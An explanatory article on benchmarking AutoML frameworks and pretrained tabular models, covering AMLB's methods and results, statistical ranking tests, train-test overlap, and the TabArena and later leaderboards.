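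This solution doesn't work for auto-sklearn 2. In *Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (2020), Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues replaced the search for similar datasets with a fixed list of 32 models that together do well on 208 OpenML datasets. They also trained a separate model on those datasets to choose the search strategy. Any of the datasets may have influenced the list, so removing one means building the list again. Feurer and colleagues checked for overlap only with the 39 datasets in AMLB's first version. More than a dozen of AMLB's current 71 classification datasets, including wilt, churn and pc4, appear among the 208 with the same numbers of rows and columns. Gijsbers and colleagues published auto-sklearn 2's scores but left it out of the overall ranking.

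The same problem now affects pretrained tabular models, which are neural networks trained on many tables in advance so that they can make predictions for a new one. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) describes a model trained partly on 71 real datasets from OpenML and Kaggle, a data science competition site, and tested on 29 from AMLB. Its developers used only training datasets with more than 10,000 rows, because all 29 test datasets were smaller. They also compared column names and checked the sources by hand. These precautions protect that test, but not necessarily later ones. *TabFORGE* (2026) lists the 43 real datasets used to train a later version, Real-TabPFN-2.5. Two of them, connect_4 and higgs, have names that match larger AMLB datasets, so anyone testing that model on the full suite would first need to check whether the data are the same.

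Simple checks can miss most of the overlap between training and test tables. *FlexTab* (2026) compared about 300,000 training tables with 158 test tables. A search for identical tables found matches for 8 of the 158. A second method, which uses a neural network to estimate how much two tables overlap, raised the total to 25. Some of the 25 are in TabArena, a newer benchmark for tabular data.

Overlap between training and test data can greatly inflate scores, though it doesn't always. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) searched the training data of Tabula-8B, a language model trained on about four million tables, for the test datasets on which it did best. The model was 99.6% accurate on a dataset about women's employment whose entire test set was in its training data. Because they searched only for the highest-scoring datasets, their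 results don't show how much overlap helps on average. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found no visible advantage for one model on two datasets it had seen in training. It ranked fifth of nine on both, as it typically did on the others.

Developers can avoid direct overlap by training only on artificial tables, as they did for many models in the credit-risk comparison. But they can still use public benchmarks to decide which version of a model to release.

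### Tuning to a public benchmark

Good public datasets are scarce, so many AutoML developers repeatedly test and revise their frameworks on the ones in AMLB. This can cause the overfitting that Bischl and colleagues expect with any fixed suite, even if the framework stores nothing about the datasets. Gijsbers and colleagues consider this less direct than the meta-learning problem, but say that nobody can assume the datasets are truly unseen. They hope a large and varied suite reduces the risk, though they haven't measured by how much.

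Collecting new datasets would help only for a while, because developers could start tuning on them as soon as the team published them. Keeping the data private would prevent this, but then independent researchers couldn't fully reproduce the results. A series of AutoML competitions kept their data private despite this. Competitors submitted their code, and the organisers ran it on datasets the competitors hadn't seen. Some of these datasets came from public sources, so the organisers reformatted them to make them harder to recognise.

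In 2019, the AMLB team tried a compromise by holding back some datasets to add later. This gives developers less time to tune on the new tasks, but only if the team keeps adding them. In the later paper, the team still planned to update the suites, partly to reduce the risk of such tuning.

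## What the AutoML Benchmark found

The first AMLB results, from 2019, are now mostly of historical interest. Gijsbers and colleagues compared four systems (Auto-WEKA, auto-sklearn, TPOT and H2O AutoML) on 39 classification datasets. They gave each system one hour per fold, and then four hours, which took about 8,000 hours of computation.

Because an AUC on one dataset can't be compared directly with a log loss on another, the team rescaled the scores:

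scaled score = (system − constant predictor) / (tuned random forest − constant predictor)

The constant predictor therefore gets 0 and the tuned random forest gets 1. This forest is AMLB's strongest baseline and is meant to resemble a person's typical first attempt. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, and AMLB tunes it by trying up to eleven values for the number of columns a tree may consider at each split.

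H2O scored 1.435 on airlines, a dataset about flight delays, so its improvement over the constant predictor was 43.5% larger than the forest's. In the team's later study, H2O had an AUC of 0.731 and the forest 0.661, which gives almost the same figure, (0.731 − 0.5) / (0.661 − 0.5) = 1.43. A high scaled score can also come from a tiny gain in AUC. H2O scored 1.730 on numerai28.6, but in the later study its AUC there was only 0.531, against 0.520 for the forest.

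Scores can also fall far below zero. Auto-WEKA scored −18.42 on helena, which has 100 classes. Log loss has no upper limit, so a system that makes confident wrong predictions can do much worse than the constant predictor, which ignores the features. To use invented numbers, if the constant predictor had a log loss of 4 and the forest had 3, a score of −18.42 would mean a log loss of 22.42.

No system beat even an untuned random forest on every dataset. H2O beat the tuned forest on 31 of the 39, but it lost to the untuned one on three and returned no result for dionis, which has 355 classes. According to the paper's text, every system did worse than a random forest on helena, but in its table H2O (1.905) and TPOT (1.676) did better.

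### Nine frameworks in 2023

In their 2024 study, Gijsbers and colleagues tested nine frameworks, mostly in their June 2023 versions, on all 104 tasks. AutoGluon's best-quality setting ranked first and TPOT last among the frameworks in almost every comparison. The others were close together. Every framework except TPOT ranked above the tuned random forest, but only AutoGluon's best-quality setting and LightAutoML did so by a statistically significant margin in every comparison.

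AutoGluon trains a fixed list of models, while most of its rivals search for a good one. It then trains a second layer of models on the original data plus the first layer's predictions, and combines the second layer's predictions into one. With more time, it trains further copies of the models on different parts of the data.

The AutoML systems did only slightly better when given four hours instead of one. AutoGluon's AUC rose from 0.838 to 0.851 on Higgs, a large physics dataset, but stayed at 0.932 on Adult.

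### When a difference in rank counts

The team ranked the frameworks on each task and averaged the ranks across all tasks. Here are some one-hour AUCs for four datasets on which the frameworks' order varies a lot.

| Dataset | AutoGluon (best quality) | LightAutoML | TPOT | Auto-sklearn | Tuned random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.927 | 0.930 | 0.910 |
| Amazon_employee_access | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.863 |
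| Madeline | 0.945 | 0.935 | 0.948 | 0.965 | 0.932 |
| Click_prediction_small | 0.710 | 0.728 | 0.715 | 0.697 | 0.689 |
| Average rank | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.75 | 3.25 | 4.75 |

AutoGluon and LightAutoML tie on Adult, so each gets a rank of 1.5. Ranks don't reflect the size of a difference. For example, auto-sklearn loses one place to LightAutoML on Adult, where it trails by 0.002, and one place to the forest on Amazon_employee_access, where it trails by 0.010.

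Following guidance that Janez Demšar published in 2006, the team first used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed more than chance would explain. It then used a Nemenyi test to find which pairs differed. Two methods differ significantly if the gap between their average ranks is at least the critical difference:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

Here k is the number of methods, N is the number of tasks, and q is a constant that grows with k and comes from a statistical table. The usual value of q allows a 5% chance of finding at least one difference when the methods are equally good.

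For the five methods and four datasets above, q is 2.728 and the critical difference is 3.05, so even AutoGluon's lead of 2.62 over the forest isn't significant. For ten methods on 104 tasks, q is 3.164 and the critical difference is 3.164 × √(110 / 624), or about 1.33. Halving this difference would take four times as many tasks.

AutoGluon's best-quality setting was generally not significantly better than the second-ranked framework, but it always beat the lowest-ranked ones significantly. Gijsbers and colleagues stress that their results do not show which framework is ultimately the best.

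### Which framework for which data

An overall rank can hide the fact that different frameworks suit different datasets, as in the invented example of methods A and B at the start. The team looked for such patterns with Bradley-Terry trees. A Bradley-Terry model gives each framework a "worth", w, and the worths add up to 1. The chance that framework i beats framework j is then:

P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

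A framework with a worth of 0.3 would beat one with a worth of 0.1 three times out of four. To build the tree, software fits this model to all the pairwise results and tests whether the worths change with a property of the datasets, such as the number of rows. If they do, it splits the datasets at the value that most improves the fit, then repeats the process within each group.

The tree for one-hour classification uses only the number of rows and features. It first splits the datasets at 8,237 rows, then splits each group by number of features.

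| Rows | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8,237 | Up to 1,301 | AutoGluon slightly ahead; auto-sklearn 2 close |
| Up to 8,237 | More than 1,301 | AutoGluon further ahead; LightAutoML among the next best |
| More than 8,237 | Up to 43 | AutoGluon far ahead; FLAML the best of the other frameworks |
| More than 8,237 | More than 43 | AutoGluon far ahead, with its own faster settings next |

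AutoGluon's lead therefore grows as the data get larger or wider. In a separate tree for two-class problems, several frameworks did better than AutoGluon on small datasets with balanced classes.

The exact cut-offs mean little. The dataset fabert has 8,237 rows and the next largest has 9,873, so any cut-off between them would split the datasets the same way. Only five datasets are in the small, wide group. The team counts each fold as a separate observation, but the ten folds of a dataset share most of their training rows, so they provide much less evidence than ten different datasets would. The close result for auto-sklearn 2 is also doubtful, because its developers used some of these datasets to design it.

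### The cost of accuracy

The team measured how quickly the finished models made predictions, both for single rows in memory and for 10,000 rows read from disk. Speeds sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, and the most accurate frameworks were generally slow. AutoGluon's best-quality setting was extremely slow because each prediction passes through many models in several layers. A bank that checks card payments as they happen may prefer a slightly less accurate model that returns predictions immediately.

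Users can sometimes get faster models without changing frameworks. AutoGluon's high-quality setting replaces groups of similar models with single ones, and another setting first discards any model that is too slow. FLAML also produced very fast models, possibly because its search takes into account how much computation each model needs. Some frameworks were both slower and less accurate than another framework.

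### Why frameworks failed

Most failures happened because a framework ran out of memory or time, usually on large datasets. The main exception was MLJAR's "compete" setting, which had 284 errors that the team attributed to bugs in the code. Three bugs, all apparently involving mismatched column names, caused 256 of them. On the Adult dataset, this setting completed no folds and so received the constant predictor's AUC of 0.5. MLJAR's faster setting scored 0.931. A few bugs can therefore greatly lower the rank of a framework that builds good models when it works.

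Crashes also occurred on two small datasets, yeast and wine-quality-white, which each have a class with only five rows. When one of those rows was in the test fold, only four were left for training, and GAMA, LightAutoML and TPOT sometimes failed. These frameworks probably split the training data into five parts for internal testing, so at least one part had no example of the class.

The benchmark team misconfigured a tenth framework, NaiveAutoML, even though its developers had helped with the integration. The team limited each model to 5% of the total time, or three minutes in a one-hour run. That was often too short to train even a random forest, so NaiveAutoML had to use weaker models. The team traced its poor scores to this setting, left it out of the main comparison and published its results in an appendix.

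### What explains a win

AMLB's main limit is that it compares whole systems, so its results don't explain why AutoGluon leads. Gijsbers and colleagues suspect that some frameworks can't match AutoGluon, however long they run, because they don't combine models in layers. But H2O also trains models on other models' predictions, and it finished well behind AutoGluon.

To find the cause, researchers would have to change one part of a framework at a time. AMLB's software can run such tests, but the published comparison doesn't include them. Rebuilding every framework from a common set of parts would allow a broader test, but the results would no longer describe the software people use.

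### Five minutes instead of an hour

A full AMLB test can be too expensive for some research groups. In *AutoML Benchmark with shorter time constraints and early stopping*, Campero Jurado, Vanschoren and Gijsbers (2025) tested whether shorter runs would lead to the same conclusions. They ran 11 frameworks, some in several settings, for 5, 10, 30 and 60 minutes per fold. They used the same 104 tasks as before, so AMLB's suites had not changed by then.

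| Framework | Average rank, 60 minutes | Average rank, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon (best quality) | 2.52 | 2.65 |
| AutoGluon (high quality) | 3.72 | 4.43 |
| AutoGluon (high quality, fast predictions) | 5.15 | 5.29 |
| LightAutoML | 5.68 | 5.17 |
| FLAML | 5.71 | 5.36 |
| MLJAR (compete) | 6.16 | 6.54 |
| H2O AutoML | 6.42 | 6.14 |
| Auto-sklearn | 6.82 | 7.17 |
| GAMA | 7.85 | 9.31 |
| TPOT | 9.05 | 8.44 |

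In the 60-minute results, the average ranks of AutoGluon's two highest-ranked settings differ by less than the critical difference of 1.33, so the difference isn't statistically significant. The same is true of any two of the five frameworks ranked from LightAutoML to auto-sklearn. The real threshold is probably somewhat higher, because the team seems to have ranked the baselines as well. The average ranks of ten methods should add up to 55, but these add up to 59.

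The rankings at different time limits correlated above 0.96. On two-class problems, no framework improved by more than about 3% after the first five minutes. The shortest limit reduced GAMA's performance the most. GAMA evolves its models from an initial set, and if it runs out of time before testing that set, it is only searching at random.

Five-minute runs are less reliable for individual datasets, especially those with more than 1,000 features. The order of the frameworks also changed a lot on seven datasets, including arcene, which has only 100 rows and so gives imprecise scores at any time limit. Short runs therefore seem good enough for a rough overall ranking, but not for choosing a framework for data with very many features.

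The team also tested early stopping, which ends a run when the results stop improving, on the five frameworks that offer it. It saved time on 89% of tasks for AutoGluon's fast-prediction setting but on only 36% for H2O, where it saved at most about 25 seconds. AutoGluon usually kept its accuracy, while TPOT's results sometimes became much better or much worse.

Campero Jurado and colleagues found no statistically significant average effect on performance, but this test is hard to trust. They report an average change of −244,612 on two-class problems, although two AUCs can't differ by more than 1.

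### TabArena's stricter choice of data

Newer work compares individual models under a common procedure, which makes it easier to see why their results differ. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced *TabArena*, a benchmark with a public leaderboard that they update as new models appear. They kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets they examined from 13 earlier benchmarks. Each had to be a real prediction problem with 500 to 250,000 training rows, a suitable licence and no irreversible data leaks. They also excluded images and any data for which random train-test splits would be wrong. As with CC18, people had to check the datasets against most of these rules by hand.

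Only 9 of CC18's 72 datasets and 15 of AMLB's 104 met TabArena's criteria. Not all of the others are faulty, since AMLB deliberately covers a wide range of sizes and its largest and smallest datasets fall outside TabArena's limits. But Erickson and colleagues found that benchmarks often used the same name for data with different features or different targets. They also object that researchers rarely maintain a benchmark after publishing it, so known errors stay in and the baselines become outdated.

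TabArena tests most models with their default settings and with 200 other configurations. It compares these using eight-fold cross-validation within the training data, and also tests a weighted combination of each model's configurations. In the initial ranking, CatBoost, a form of gradient boosting, came first when each model was limited to its single best configuration, but the neural network TabM came first when configurations were combined.

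TabArena uses AutoGluon as a reference for what a practitioner can easily achieve in four hours. It doesn't require identical hardware, and some models run on GPUs while others don't, so it controls computing power less strictly than AMLB did.

The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. The expected chance that model A beats model B on a dataset depends on the difference between their ratings, R:

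P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 400 Elo points means a 91% chance of winning. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, where a method with rating R has a worth proportional to 10^(R/400). TabArena sets the rating of an untuned random forest at 1,000.

### AutoGluon against pretrained models

Pretrained tabular models have almost caught up with AutoGluon. In TabArena's first results, TabPFNv2 beat AutoGluon on the 33 datasets small enough for TabPFNv2 to handle. By 10 June 2026, the newer TabPFN-3 was close behind AutoGluon on all 51 datasets, according to a copy of the leaderboard in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*.

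| Method | Elo | Training | Prediction | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon 1.5 (extreme, 4 hours) | 1695 | 289 | 4.03 | GPU |
| TabPFN-3 (default) | 1673 | 4.97 | 0.58 | GPU |
| TabICLv2 (default) | 1596 | 4.02 | 0.38 | GPU |
| LightGBM (tuned and combined) | 1433 | 417 | 2.64 | CPU |
| Random forest (tuned and combined) | 1171 | – | – | CPU |

AutoGluon's 22-point lead over TabPFN-3 corresponds to a 53% chance of beating it, and their uncertainty ranges overlap widely. TabPFN-3 needs no tuning and trained in about a fiftieth of the time AutoGluon took. Both are well ahead of LightGBM, the best boosted-tree method. TabPFN-3 should beat LightGBM on about 80% of datasets, but LightGBM doesn't need a GPU.

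Several of TabArena's creators disclose that they develop AutoGluon or helped create TabPFNv2. The blog Mindful Modeler (2026) reports no sign of wrongdoing but says an independent evaluation would be preferable. Others can check the results using the public code and data.

The same research community has since tested harder kinds of data. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark that compares 11 models, not including AutoGluon, on 142 datasets. Pretrained models did best on small datasets and ordinary random splits, and remained competitive on data split by time, up to 100,000 training rows. Tuned trees and conventional neural networks did better on larger datasets and on grouped data, where a model must predict for, say, a new hospital or customer.

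The result for large datasets partly reflects missing runs. The team didn't run two of the three pretrained models on datasets with more than 100,000 rows, and gave them the score of an untuned random forest. They left out TabDPT at this size because cross-validation on a million rows would have required eight million passes through the model.

The order among pretrained models may already have changed. Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark*, updated in October 2026, tested 13 models on 19 datasets. LimiX-2 came first with an Elo of 1503, ahead of Kumo-Tabular at 1438 and TabPFN-3.5 at 1363. TabPFN-3 scored 961, below TabICLv2 at 1022, which reverses their order on TabArena. These ratings use a different scale from TabArena's and come from far fewer datasets. The test also left out AutoGluon, so it can't show whether a newer model has overtaken AutoGluon.
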